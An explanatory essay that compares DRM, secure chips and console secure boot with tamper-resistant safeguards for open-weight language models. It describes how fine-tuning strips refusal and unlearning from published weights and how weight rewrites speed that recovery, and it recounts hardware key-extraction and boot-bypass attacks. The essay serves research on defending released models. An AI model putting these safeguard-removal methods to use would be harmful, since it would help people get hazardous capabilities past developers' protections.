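# Keeping a secret versus preventing a change: what DRM and secure hardware can and cannot teach about tamper-resistant open-weight AI models

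## What is the difference between keeping a secret and preventing a change?

Digital rights management (DRM) is the set of techniques that film studios, game publishers and music services use to limit what customers can do with the copies they receive. Secure hardware means chips, such as those in bank cards and phones, that keep a few sensitive numbers hidden from whoever is holding the device. Engineers have been building both for decades, and other people have been breaking both for about as long, so there is a good record of what happens when attackers own the device or copy they are attacking.

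Some AI developers publish complete models for anyone to download, but want them to stay useless to a person seeking help with, say, a biological weapon. DRM and secure chips are the obvious precedent. How far that precedent applies depends on an old distinction in security between hiding information and stopping someone from altering it. DRM mostly hides information, whereas a developer who has published a model has nothing left to hide and is trying to prevent a change.

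### What the holder of an open-weight model has

A language model is a fairly short program plus a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program only multiplies and adds, so the weights determine the output. Developers set the weights by training the model. In pre-training, the long first phase, a computer works through trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), predicts each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Each round of adjustments is called a step, or update.

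*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download. A holder, meaning anyone who has the weights and controls the machine they run on, does not need the developer's permission for anything. The developer cannot watch what the holder does or recall the copy if it turns out to be flawed.

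Fine-tuning continues training a working model on a small, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to install refusal, a trained tendency to decline harmful requests, and other people use the same computation to remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates safeguards as much easier to strip from open-weight models than from models that stay on a company's servers. It lists fine-tuning for a harmful purpose, undoing the earlier safety training, and deleting the protective code around the model as ways to do this.

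Refusal leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Unlearning is further training meant to remove that knowledge. Researchers usually test whether it worked with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons topics. The biology part is called WMDP-Bio. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous material rather than the material itself, so a score is an indirect measure. Random guessing would give a score of about 25%, so a model near that level appears to lack the knowledge, but fine-tuning can raise its score again.

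### Detecting a change

Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996), in *Overview of Cryptography*, the opening chapter of a standard handbook, describe confidentiality as keeping the content of information from everyone except those authorised to have it. In their account, assuring integrity requires the ability to *detect* unauthorised alteration, but does not require making it impossible. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST lists about two dozen definitions of *integrity*, three of which include the same qualification, that nobody has changed the data "in an unauthorized and undetected manner".

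Suppose a customer sends a bank an instruction to pay £100, together with a short code computed from the message and a key that only the customer and the bank know. A thief intercepts the message and changes 100 to 900. The bank recomputes the code, gets a mismatch and rejects the instruction. Integrity held even though the thief changed the message, because the bank acted as a verifier, which means it checked the message and had the power to refuse it. NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry describes this check as obtaining assurance that data has not changed since someone created an authentication code or digital signature for it. A phone does the same when it checks its maker's signature on an update before installing it.

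The thief can alter a private copy of the payment message without causing harm, because the copy has no effect until the bank acts on it. With an AI model, the private copy is the whole danger. Its holder can alter the weights and use them without presenting them to anyone, so a verifier has no opportunity to check them.

### Two games

Cryptographers make a vague aim like "secure" precise by describing a game that specifies what the defender does, what the attacker receives, and what counts as a win.

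In the secrecy game, the defender encrypts a film with a random 128-bit key and hands over everything except the key. The attacker wins by getting the key or the decrypted film. There are 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, so an attacker who tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than five trillion years on average to find the right one. Real attackers instead look for the place where the player stores the key, or they copy the film after decryption. The game is still a fair picture of what the defender has to guard, which is one short number and the few places where the player uses it.

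The modification game comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The defender applies a safeguard to a model and publishes the resulting weights. The defender wants the model to score well on safety and general ability, and wants the safety score to stay high after the attacker's move. The attacker can change any of the weights and tries to push the safety score as low as possible within a reasonable computing budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. Where the safeguard concerns dangerous knowledge, the safety score is the error rate on the relevant WMDP questions, so a model that guesses has a safety score of 75% and the attacker tries to lower it. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks.

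The game has to include general ability because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could otherwise get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise. Nobody could fine-tune the result into a weapons adviser in 500 steps, but the model would be useless.

Their threat model has no matching condition on the attacker, who in principle might win with a model that has lost most of its other abilities. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, allow for one: an evaluator can count only those attacks that keep the loss of usefulness within a fixed tolerance. They also turn the contest into a measurement of time. Take a set of examples of the unwanted behaviour, and a loss L, a number that is high when the model does badly on those examples. Specify an attack A completely: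 which weights the attacker trains, with which algorithm, in steps of what size. Then start from θ, train, and write θ_t for the weights after t steps. The recovery time is

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t at which the expected loss L(θ_t) is at or below a threshold ε,

and it is infinite if the loss never gets there. Since the attacker chooses the attack, the figure that matters is the smallest τ over every attack in the family under consideration. If three attacks need 900, 400 and 60 steps, the recovery time is 60, and a developer who tried only the slowest one will publish a number that is fifteen times too high.

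Combining the two papers gives the game that matters for open-weight models. The defender publishes weights θ. The attacker produces new weights θ′ and wins if θ′ is harmful enough, is still useful enough, and can be reached from θ within a given budget. The defender wins only if no such θ′ exists.

### Sixteen bytes against sixteen gigabytes

A film player might hide a 128-bit key, which is 16 bytes. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each is 16 gigabytes, a billion times the size of the key.

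| | Film player with a hidden key | 8-billion-parameter open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender keeps back | 16 bytes | Nothing |
| What the attacker starts with | The player and the encrypted film | All 16 gigabytes |
| What wins | That one key, or the film | Any weights that are harmful enough and useful enough |
| What a near miss is worth | Nothing | Most of the way there |
| What the defender can do to raise the price | Add a bit to the key, which doubles the search | Nothing so dependable |

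Counting the possibilities is a misleading way to compare the two attackers' jobs, for two reasons. There are 2^128 possible keys and 2^(128 billion) possible settings of the weights, a number with tens of billions of digits, which makes attacking the model look far harder.

One difference is that an attacker fine-tuning a model gets guidance at every step. Someone guessing the key to an encrypted film gets no hint about what to try next, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces garbage just as a key with every bit wrong does. In fine-tuning, the computer works out which way to move each of the model's 8 billion weights to make the harmful answers a little more likely. The attacker also starts with a model that can already write, reason and follow instructions, which is most of what they want.

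The other reason is that a great many settings of the weights would work for the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to recover the exact weights the developer had before adding the safeguard. Any weights that behave badly enough will do, and an enormous number of settings produce even a single behaviour. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b will multiply by six if a = 2 and b = 3, if a = 1 and b = 6, or if a = 100 and b = 0.06. Real models have the same redundancy. In a language model's attention layers, which work out which earlier words bear on the current one, anyone who has the weights can scale up one block and scale down its partner by the same factor without changing any output, rounding aside.

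These function-preserving rewrites leave the model's behaviour unchanged but affect how quickly it learns. Rosati and colleagues trained a miniature version of BERT, an older language model, on a task and then used an unlearning procedure to remove what it had learned. This cut its accuracy from 91.7% to an average of 53.4%, close to the 50% of a model with random weights. In one run, an attacker who fine-tuned the resulting weights needed 280 steps to restore the task. After a rewrite of the attention weights, the same attack on the same data needed 25. This comparison comes from a single run of a very small model, so we can't assume the same elevenfold difference in larger models. But the two sets of weights gave the same answers to every question before the attack, so no test of the released model's answers could have distinguished them.

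This is a problem for the defender, who has to make harmful settings hard to reach from the published θ and from every rewrite of θ that an attacker can easily make. The film player's designer, by contrast, knows exactly which 16 bytes to protect.

Neither keeping a secret nor preventing a change comes with a guarantee of permanent success. Menezes and colleagues note that cryptographers usually express security as a work factor, the amount of work needed to break a system with the best methods currently known. Recovery time is the same kind of measure and has the same weakness. A better attack can always reduce it, so a measured recovery time gives a developer only an upper bound on how hard the attack is.

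### Why a holder can always replace the model

A developer cannot get integrity in the strict sense, where a holder can run the published model only as published. A check on the weights is a piece of computation, and if it runs on the holder's machine, the holder can delete it. Casper and colleagues make this point about the filters that companies place around a model to catch dangerous questions and answers, which can be valuable but which anyone with access to the model can trivially switch off.

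Building the check into the weights doesn't help either, because weights are numbers that some program has to read, and the holder picks the program. That program can send harmless questions to the published model and dangerous ones to a different model. It can also paste a textbook chapter into each question, so that a model that knows nothing about a subject can answer from the supplied text. In both cases θ is unchanged, but the system as a whole does what the developer wanted to prevent. The holder can also overwrite the original file with another model's.

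Cryptographers have formalized this. In *Non-Malleable Codes*, Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs (2010) consider an attacker who applies some function to a stored, encoded message before it is decoded. Ideally, the decoder would either return the original message or detect the tampering. But an attacker can replace the stored version with another valid encoding, prepared in advance, and the decoder will not detect the change. They therefore propose a weaker guarantee, that the decoder returns either the original message or something unrelated to it. Even this guarantee fails if the attacker may apply any function, because the attacker can decode the message, flip its last bit and encode it again.

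Fine-tuning is more like this decode-and-flip attack than the overwrite, because it keeps nearly everything of value in the original and changes the one part the developer cared about.

Dziembowski and colleagues prove security only against limited attackers. They assume, for instance, that the attacker can change each stored bit only without regard to the others, and that the attacker cannot touch the decoding circuit. Without that last assumption, they note, an attacker could replace the computation with one that prints out the secret, and no security would be possible. They also discuss an older scheme that protects against every practical tampering function by storing a digital signature next to the data. That scheme needs a secret signing key and a checking circuit that the attacker cannot touch. A published model has no secret signing key, and its holder owns the checking circuit and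 can change it.

Strict integrity is the wrong goal for a developer. A holder who swaps in a different model has defeated it, but they could have used that model without ever downloading θ, so in this case the release has made nobody more dangerous. A developer can reasonably want the release not to make harmful behaviour much easier to reach than it already was. Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion on practical grounds. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so anti-tampering techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

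Whatever the defender does to the weights θ, an attacker can ignore them and train a comparable model from scratch without safeguards. Protecting the weights therefore cannot make harmful behaviour harder to obtain than it would be by training that model. Tamirisa and colleagues include this limit in their threat model by assuming that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computation that went into pre-training, because at that point the attacker could train their own model.

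A release of pure noise reaches the ceiling exactly because it gives the attacker no help, and a useful release almost certainly falls short of it. The miniature BERT experiment helps explain why. A pre-trained model that had never seen the target task learned it in about 75 steps, while a model that started from random weights had still not learned it after 1,000. Pre-training had given the first model a general head start. A developer who publishes a capable model gives that head start to everyone, including attackers.

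The ceiling can also fall after release. An attacker can train a replacement on the published model's own outputs, which is probably cheaper than starting from raw text. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a paper on protecting images from misuse with open-weight image generators, excludes this attack from its scope on the ground that no defence in the weights can withstand it even in principle. If a rival publishes a model of similar ability with no safeguards, the ceiling drops to the effort of downloading it.

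A claim of tamper resistance is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how large an attack the model can withstand. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested models trained without dangerous biology texts, reports resistance to hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The toughest attack in that test is far below the ceiling, because the computation needed for a given model grows roughly with the number of tokens, and a pre-training run of one trillion tokens is more than 3,000 times as long. The paper also raises the question of whether 10,000 steps is enough, and notes that an attacker could run a few thousand more for very little money.

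## How do DRM systems and secure elements protect a secret?

Blu-ray discs use a DRM scheme called the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Its designers expected attackers to get into some players, so they included a way to recover afterwards. AACS LA, the body that licenses the scheme, publishes the specification and keeps only the keys secret.

### From the player's keys to the film

AACS relies on AES, a standard cipher that scrambles and unscrambles data with the same 128-bit key. The licensing body, AACS LA, gives secret Device Keys to manufacturers, who put a set of them into each player (*Advanced Access Content System*, 2019). For pre-recorded films, a set contains 253 keys. When a customer inserts a disc, the player works through four steps.

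1. The player reads the Media Key Block, a table of encrypted entries on the disc, and uses its Device Keys to decrypt one entry. The result is the Media Key, Km. All players that AACS LA still accepts get the same Km, even if they hold different Device Keys.
2. The player reads the Volume ID, a number that the factory stores on the disc in a way home recorders can't duplicate. It then calculates the Volume Unique Key, Kvu = G(Km, Volume ID).
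3. With Kvu, the player decrypts the Title Key, Kt, which the disc carries in encrypted form.
4. With Kt, the player decrypts the film.

The G in step 2 is a one-way function. AACS defines it as G(x, y) = D(x, y) ⊕ y, where D(x, y) means decrypting y with the key x, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. A player can calculate G in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. A thief who finds Kvu can open that release but can't work out Km or the Device Keys from it. The Volume ID protects against simple copying. A bit-for-bit copy on a blank disc lacks the right ID, so the player calculates the wrong Kvu.

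### Shutting out a player

If attackers extract a player's Device Keys, AACS LA can revoke them by changing the Media Key Block on future discs so that those keys can no longer be used to compute Km. Revocation uses a tree of keys, a method that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001.

Suppose there are only eight players, each with a place at the bottom of a tree that splits in two at every level. Every point in the tree has a key, and anyone who has a key can calculate the keys below it. Player 3's Device Keys let it calculate every key except those on the path from its own place up to the top, so the only place whose key it can't calculate is its own. To shut out player 3, AACS LA encrypts Km with the key for place 3. The other seven players can calculate that key and decrypt Km.

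This trick doesn't work for two players at once, because players 3 and 6 can each calculate the key that the other lacks. So every smaller part of the tree, down to each pair of players, also has its own set of keys, which only the players in that part can calculate. AACS LA encrypts Km once for players 1 to 4, with the key for place 3 in that half's set, and once for players 5 to 8, with the key for place 6 in their half's set. On average the block needs 1.28 entries per revocation, so it stays fairly short even after many revocations. A player in this small scheme needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 Device Keys. The real figure of 253 is 22 + 21 + … + 1, which suggests a tree with 22 levels and room for about 4.2 million sets of keys.

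Some early pay-TV systems did the opposite. Their cards opened every channel until the broadcaster sent a signal switching off the ones a subscriber hadn't paid for (Anderson and Kuhn 1996, *Tamper Resistance*). The card needed a higher voltage to change its memory, which it received through a particular metal contact. Subscribers covered that contact with tape, cancelled their subscriptions and kept watching. AACS doesn't need to send the compromised player a message, because the new disc contains nothing that the old keys can turn into Km.

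Attackers can respond by hiding which player they have broken. They keep its keys private and run a server that gives out the Title Key for one film at a time. To trace the attackers, AACS LA also issues each player 256 Sequence Keys, which lead different players to different variants of the Media Key. The variants a server uses help AACS LA identify the broken player and revoke its Device Keys.

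### What the attackers of CSS and AACS obtained

DVDs used an earlier scheme, the Content Scramble System (CSS). It had 40-bit keys, a cipher that its designers tried to keep secret, and no revocation. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, so a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under 13 days. In 1999, attackers avoided this search by taking a key from a poorly protected software DVD player, and a program called DeCSS, which saved the unscrambled film to a hard disk, spread across the internet. Other people soon found weaknesses in the cipher itself that let a program open discs without any player's key.

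Breaking CSS, the encryption scheme used on DVDs, let other people decrypt every DVD already on sale and every one released later. The studios could not switch to a new scheme because the players already in people's homes could only read CSS.

AACS did better on all three counts, and attackers targeted the players rather than the cipher. From December 2006 they ran film players on PCs under a debugger, a tool for inspecting the memory of a running program, and copied out Title Keys. In February 2007 they found a Processing Key, which a player derives from its Device Keys and uses to decrypt an entry in the Media Key Block. That key worked for every AACS disc released up to then. Device Keys from the program WinDVD appeared less than two weeks later.

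| What attackers published | What it opened | What AACS LA could do |
|---|---|---|
| A Title Key | One film | Nothing about discs already sold |
| A Processing Key | Every disc with the same Media Key Block | Put a new block on later discs |
| A set of Device Keys | Every disc until revocation | Revoke the set on later discs |
| The decrypted film | That film, for anyone, on any device | Ask websites to take it down |

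In April 2007 AACS LA revoked the Device Keys of WinDVD and PowerDVD, and customers had to update either program before it would play new films. The new Media Key Block was due to reach shops on 22 May, but attackers got round it on 17 May. A later block, from August 2008, was broken on the day it came out, while one from October 2008 lasted about six months.

AACS LA also sent legal takedown notices to websites that published the February key, which is 16 bytes long and fits on one line. Administrators at Digg and Wikipedia tried to remove the key but eventually let it stay.

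So revocation sometimes limited the value of a stolen key for months and sometimes didn't limit it at all. It did nothing about films that someone had already decrypted, and every player has to decrypt a film to show it to a paying customer.

### Keys that stay inside the chip

The PC players were weak because they had to put their keys into memory that the computer's owner could read. A secure element is a small chip that stores a key and does the calculations that use it, so the key never has to leave the chip.

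*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes how this works in a FIDO token, a small device for signing in to websites. When someone registers the token with a website, the chip generates a pair of matching keys, sends the public key to the website and keeps the private one. At each sign-in, the website sends a new challenge, the chip signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Someone who records the exchange can't use that signature to sign in later, because the next challenge will be different.

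Banks use a bigger device for the same purpose. Anderson and Kuhn describe the VISA security module, which generates and checks customers' PINs, as basically a safe with a microcomputer in it. The bank's own programmers can use it without seeing the PINs or the keys that protect them. Opening the lid trips switches that cut the power to the memory, which erases the keys.

Erasure takes time because low-power memory chips hold their contents for many seconds after losing power, and an attacker who cools them with liquid nitrogen can extend that to minutes or even hours. A service engineer could also disable the alarm on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accept this risk because they keep the modules in a computer room and watch who goes in. Anderson and Kuhn regard unsupervised access as the critical question, and the owner of a bank card or pay-TV card can have it for as long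 as they like. The card also has no battery, so it can't erase anything while unpowered.

### What it costs to open a chip

Anderson and Kuhn borrow three classes of attacker from researchers at IBM. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with moderately sophisticated equipment. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders who often have very good tools. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and buy whatever they need.

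Class I attackers could carry out much of what the paper reports. Uncovering a smartcard's chip without damaging it took a sharp knife, nitric acid and acetone, all bought from a pharmacy for $30. More ambitious attackers could rewire a chip with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and lays down microscopic tracks. These machines cost several million dollars, but pay-TV pirates could rent time on one.

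Kuhn attacked the Dallas DS5002FP, which a European signals agency had described as the most secure processor on general sale. The chip kept its programs encrypted in external memory and decrypted each byte as it read it. Kuhn searched all 65,536 possible values of two encrypted bytes for a pair that made the chip send the following byte to its output pins. At more than 300 tries a second, that search takes less than four minutes. He then tried all 256 values of the following byte, which told him how the chip decrypted every value at that address. Each neighbouring address typically took fewer than 2,500 further tries. Soon he could write a short program, encrypted the way the chip expected, that made it output the contents of its memory.

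The attack needed an ordinary PC and about $300 of parts, and Kuhn developed it in less than three months in a student laboratory. It didn't require breaking the cipher or opening the chip. Anderson and Kuhn quote the view of a senior official at a military agency, who had read a draft, that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that a designer can at most impose cost and delay.

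Modern secure elements are much harder targets, and they go through years of official testing. Roche's attack shows what a break looks like now. His target was an Infineon chip inside the YubiKey 5, a very common FIDO token. To sign a challenge, the chip picks a fresh random number k, calculates a number r from it, and then calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

where d is the private key, h is a short digest of the challenge, N is a fixed public number, and "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

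d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod N

Everything on the right except k is public, so the chip has to keep k as secret as d. Infineon's software calculated k⁻¹ with a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. Roche opened the token's case, held a small probe over the chip to record its electromagnetic signals while it signed, and used the timings to calculate k and then d.

Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey recordings he used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, though he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker needs the token for a few minutes. The analysis afterwards took about 24 hours, but Roche thinks more engineering could cut that to less than an hour. Roche's company, NinjaLab, says that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest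 level. Finding it took two years, but Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks.

But this attack yields much less than the one on WinDVD. The thief gets a clone of one token for one account, and it stops working as soon as the owner revokes that credential. If the website also asks for a password, the thief needs that too. The next victim's token has a different key, so the thief has to obtain that token and repeat the measurements. Roche still advises people to use the affected tokens rather than go without one.

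### Why chip cards held

Bank cards used to rely on a magnetic stripe, which gave the same data to every reader. A criminal who copied the stripe could make a working card. The chip that replaced it contains a key, which it uses to create a new authentication code for each payment. The bank checks this code, so a code copied from one payment does not work for another.

British shops finished the switch from signatures to chip and PIN in February 2006. Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone* (2026), a trade-press report on the industry body's anniversary statement, says losses from counterfeit cards have since fallen by 95 per cent, while the number of cards has grown by more than 25 million. ATM Marketplace (2016) reported an earlier industry figure, a fall of £81.9 million in yearly counterfeit losses between 2004 and 2014. The chip probably didn't cause the whole decline,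 since banks also got better at spotting unusual payments over those years. It still looks like the main reason, because it removed what counterfeiters had been copying.

The chip helped much less with online and phone purchases, where it plays no part. Criminals moved there and stole £215 million in the first half of 2025, often by tricking customers into giving away their one-time passcodes.

Chip cards did well even though attackers can break individual chips, because each one is worth little. A card's key is good for one account, and the bank can block that account in seconds. Card issuers do this routinely. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit passed 2,774,022 compromised card numbers back to issuers so that they could act on them (*Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 2026). Ten years before the switch, Anderson and Kuhn wrote that a prudent engineer makes sure that breaking a moderate number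 of cards or terminals won't be disastrous. They worried about electronic wallets, most of which relied on the same secrets in every retailer's terminal.

Mobile phones show what happens without that precaution. An eSIM is a chip that holds mobile subscriptions as downloadable files, and the networks trust any chip with a valid certificate. According to Security Explorations' *eSIM security*, researchers extracted the private key from a certified chip made by Kigen. With that one key, they could download subscription files from AT&T, Vodafone, China Mobile and other operators in unencrypted form, including the secret keys inside. They had bought all the subscriptions they tested, and they say files other customers have already downloaded should be out of reach. Kigen (2025) says most eSIM chips aren't vulnerable, and it has since blocked the route the researchers used to load their code.

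### What recovery depends on

A bank can recover from a cloned card because the secret is small, the attacker either has it or doesn't, and the bank can replace it.

A small secret is easier to isolate. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how researchers used a laser to make a chip skip the signature check on its software, which let them run any program on it. The hardware that stored the chip's secrets still protected them. A small secret is also quick to destroy. Anderson and Kuhn heard that, when American engineers tested a control device for nuclear weapons, chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion meant to destroy it, so the engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts more than a millimetre apart.

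Whether an attacker has the key is close to a yes-or-no question. Leaks can add up, and Roche notes that a few bits of k from each of several signatures are enough to calculate the whole private key. But the clone doesn't work until the attacker has finished that calculation. If the owner changes the key first, the work is wasted, because the new key is a fresh random number and knowing all or most of the old one doesn't help to find it.

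Some systems have nobody with the power to replace a key. Tangem sells cards that store the key to their owner's cryptocurrency in a Samsung chip with a very high security certificate. *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, by Ledger Donjon, the research team of a rival wallet maker, describes firing a single laser pulse as the chip checks whether to allow a password reset. The chip then accepted a new password. The key stayed inside the card, but the attacker could use it to sign any payment.

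The laboratory cost about $250,000, and each further card took about two hours once the team had found the right settings. The attack leaves visible damage, so a thief can't return the card unnoticed. Tangem can't patch the cards in circulation, because they have no way to receive an update. A bank would block a stolen card and post a new one, but a Tangem customer who loses a card has to move the money to a different wallet before the thief gets to it.

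## How do devices stop their owners from changing the software?

A secure element keeps a key secret from the person who holds the card. Makers of phones and games consoles have a harder goal, which is to sell a complete working computer that runs only software they have approved, even if the buyer wants to run something else. These devices are the closest hardware precedent for a tamper-resistant model, because in both cases the attacker owns the machine and the defender is trying to prevent a change.

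The conflict is clearest with game consoles. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) describes a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen on Xbox One security. Xbox security has to defend against the console's owner, whereas PC security protects the owner from outsiders. Companies sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games, so consoles that play pirated games can ruin the business.

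### Secure boot

The usual method is secure boot, in which each program checks the next one before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* sets out the sequence:

1. When the owner turns the phone on, the main processor runs a short program called Boot ROM. The factory builds it into the chip, and nobody can alter it afterwards. It contains Apple's public key.
2. Boot ROM finds the next program, a bootloader called iBoot, and checks Apple's signature on it. It runs iBoot only if the signature is valid.
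3. iBoot does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. If iBoot fails the check, the phone goes into a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

To sign a program, a company first computes its hash, a short digest that is completely different if even one bit of the program changes. It then signs the hash with its private key. The phone recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

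Signature checking doesn't require any secrets on the phone. The public key can't make signatures, so reading it doesn't help an attacker. But owners must not be able to replace it with their own public key, because they could then approve their own software. Apple can therefore protect gigabytes of software by keeping one private key secret, which never needs to leave the company, and preventing changes to one small program in the chip.

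Microsoft's designers assumed that an Xbox owner could attach any equipment to any pin and replace any component with a fake. They trusted only the processor, whose features are so small (28 nanometres) that altering it would cost far more than piracy could save. They distrusted everything the processor read from disk, flash storage or even working memory. According to 3mdeb, they aimed to make a hack cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600.

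### Remote attestation

Some device makers let owners run whatever software they like but give other computers a way to find out what is running. This is called remote attestation. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general design and was published by the body that writes the internet's technical standards. A bank could use remote attestation to deal only with phones whose software is intact.

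1. The bank's checking service, the verifier, sends the phone a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. A protected part of the phone collects hashes of the software that the phone has started.
3. The protected part signs the hashes and the nonce with an attestation key, which the rest of the phone can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
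5. The bank's payment system receives the verdict and decides whether to go ahead.

The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old report, much as a website's challenge to a sign-in token stops the reuse of an old response. The report also reveals a modified kernel, because the bootloader hashes the kernel before starting it. The report can still go out of date, since the software might change immediately after the phone signs. Birkholz and colleagues say that a designer can shorten this gap but not eliminate it.

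They also say that in many cases the device's owner must not be able to extract or modify the attestation key, citing phones and sign-in tokens as examples. An owner with the key could use any computer to sign a false report.

Secure boot and remote attestation both need a signing key that the owner lacks and a verifier that the owner can't replace. With secure boot, the verifier is Boot ROM, which can stop the machine from starting. With attestation, it's a remote computer that someone else controls. That computer can only withhold what it controls, such as a payment, a medical record or access to a network, so an owner who wants none of those things can ignore it.

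### The PlayStation 3: a recovered signing key

In December 2010 a group of hackers called fail0verflow presented an attack on Sony's PlayStation 3. Their slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), describe a console with nearly every protection then in use, including signed programs, a chain of boot stages, and a separate protected processor core for sensitive code.

The group first found a bug in one of the loaders, the programs that check and start other programs. In their view, this bug had already broken the chain on every console sold. It gave them keys that let them decrypt and read Sony's software but not sign software of their own.

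Sony signed programs with the YubiKey's formula, s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N, but used the same k for every signature instead of a fresh one. Any two signatures then have the same r, and subtracting one from the other removes the private key, d, from the equation:

s₁ − s₂ = k⁻¹(h₁ − h₂) mod N

The attacker knows both signatures and the programs' digests, h₁ and h₂, so this gives k:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod N

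The last step is the same as Roche's, d = (k·s₁ − h₁) / r mod N.

An example with small numbers shows how little work this is. Suppose N is 23, the private key is 7, and Sony always uses k = 5, for which r is 3. Programs with digests 4 and 10 get the signatures 5 and 20. The attacker subtracts the digests to get 4 − 10 = −6, which is 17 modulo 23, and the signatures to get 5 − 20 = −15, which is 8. Dividing 17 by 8 modulo 23 gives k = 5, because 8 × 5 = 40 = 23 + 17. The private key is then (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7.

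Roche needed a probe and a day of computing to get k from a YubiKey. Sony's signing key wasn't in the console, and the group worked it out from the signatures on Sony's own software. Asecuritysite's *Not Playing Randomly* (2018) notes that an intruder with such a key can produce validly signed software, and that the group broke the signatures on both the hypervisor (the program that supervises the operating system) and ordinary programs.

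The consoles' signature check still worked as Sony had designed it, and it accepted software signed by anyone who had the key. Sony could update most of the boot stages, but the slides list two early loaders that it could neither update nor revoke. A stolen AACS key opens films, but the licensing body can block it from opening new discs. A company whose signing key leaks has to change what every device already sold will accept, and it may have no way to update the part that checks signatures.

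The slides also list how long other devices lasted. Hackers broke the iPad in a day, the iPhone in 11 days, the Wii in a month and the Xbox 360 in 12 months, while the PlayStation 3 lasted four years. The group says this is because Sony originally let owners install Linux, and the serious attacks came after it withdrew that option. By its count, the console lasted about 12 months from then. SiliconANGLE (2011) also thought Sony had provoked the attack. The list was made by people who wanted open consoles, so it's weak evidence that openness protects a device. But in most of its rows, the hackers' aim was to run Linux or homemade programs, and piracy is listed as a side effect.

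### The Switch and the Xbox One: flaws in the checker

The Nintendo Switch's protection against unauthorized software was broken in 2018 without anyone recovering a signing key. Its processor, Nvidia's Tegra X1, has a rescue mode in Boot ROM that lets a factory or repair shop load software over USB. The mode was meant to accept only signed software, but a programming error let a connected computer take control of the chip before the chip had checked any signature. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* and Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018) describe this flaw, which several people found independently.

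An attacker with a Switch and a USB cable could run any software on it and copy out all its secrets, including the cryptographic keys in the chip. If the attacker left the internal storage alone, the console's normal software couldn't detect the attack. Temkin proposed no solution for devices already in customers' hands. Nobody can alter boot ROM, which makes it a safe place to begin the chain but also meant that Nintendo couldn't repair it. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to hardware, uses the Switch as its example of a flaw that a company can fix only in newly made units.

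Unlike Sony's error, the attack on the Switch didn't reveal Nintendo's signing key, because a console needs only the public half of the key pair. The attacker also needed physical access to the console and had to repeat the attack every time it started. But Sony could correct how it signed future software, whereas every Switch with the faulty chip will have the flaw for as long as the console works.

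The Xbox One held out much longer. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen wrote that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, and that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 were the first to go nearly six years without that happening. The Xbox One lasted until March 2026, more than 12 years after its launch, when Markus Gaasedelen broke it by cutting the processor's voltage for a tiny fraction of a second at two exact moments during start-up (Schneier on Security, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, 2026). One drop made the chip skip the step that sets up memory protection. The other disturbed a copying operation, so the chip ran data Gaasedelen had supplied.

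It lasted partly because Microsoft had planned for almost every layer to be broken. According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the kernel, the hypervisor and the firmware each had their own protection and depended on keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version didn't help anyone run the next. Gaasedelen attacked the boot code in the chip, the only critical part that Microsoft couldn't replace. TechSpot (2026) calls the attack unpatchable but expects it to do Microsoft little harm, since newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One. The design met Microsoft's own standard, which was to make an attack cost the price of ten games.

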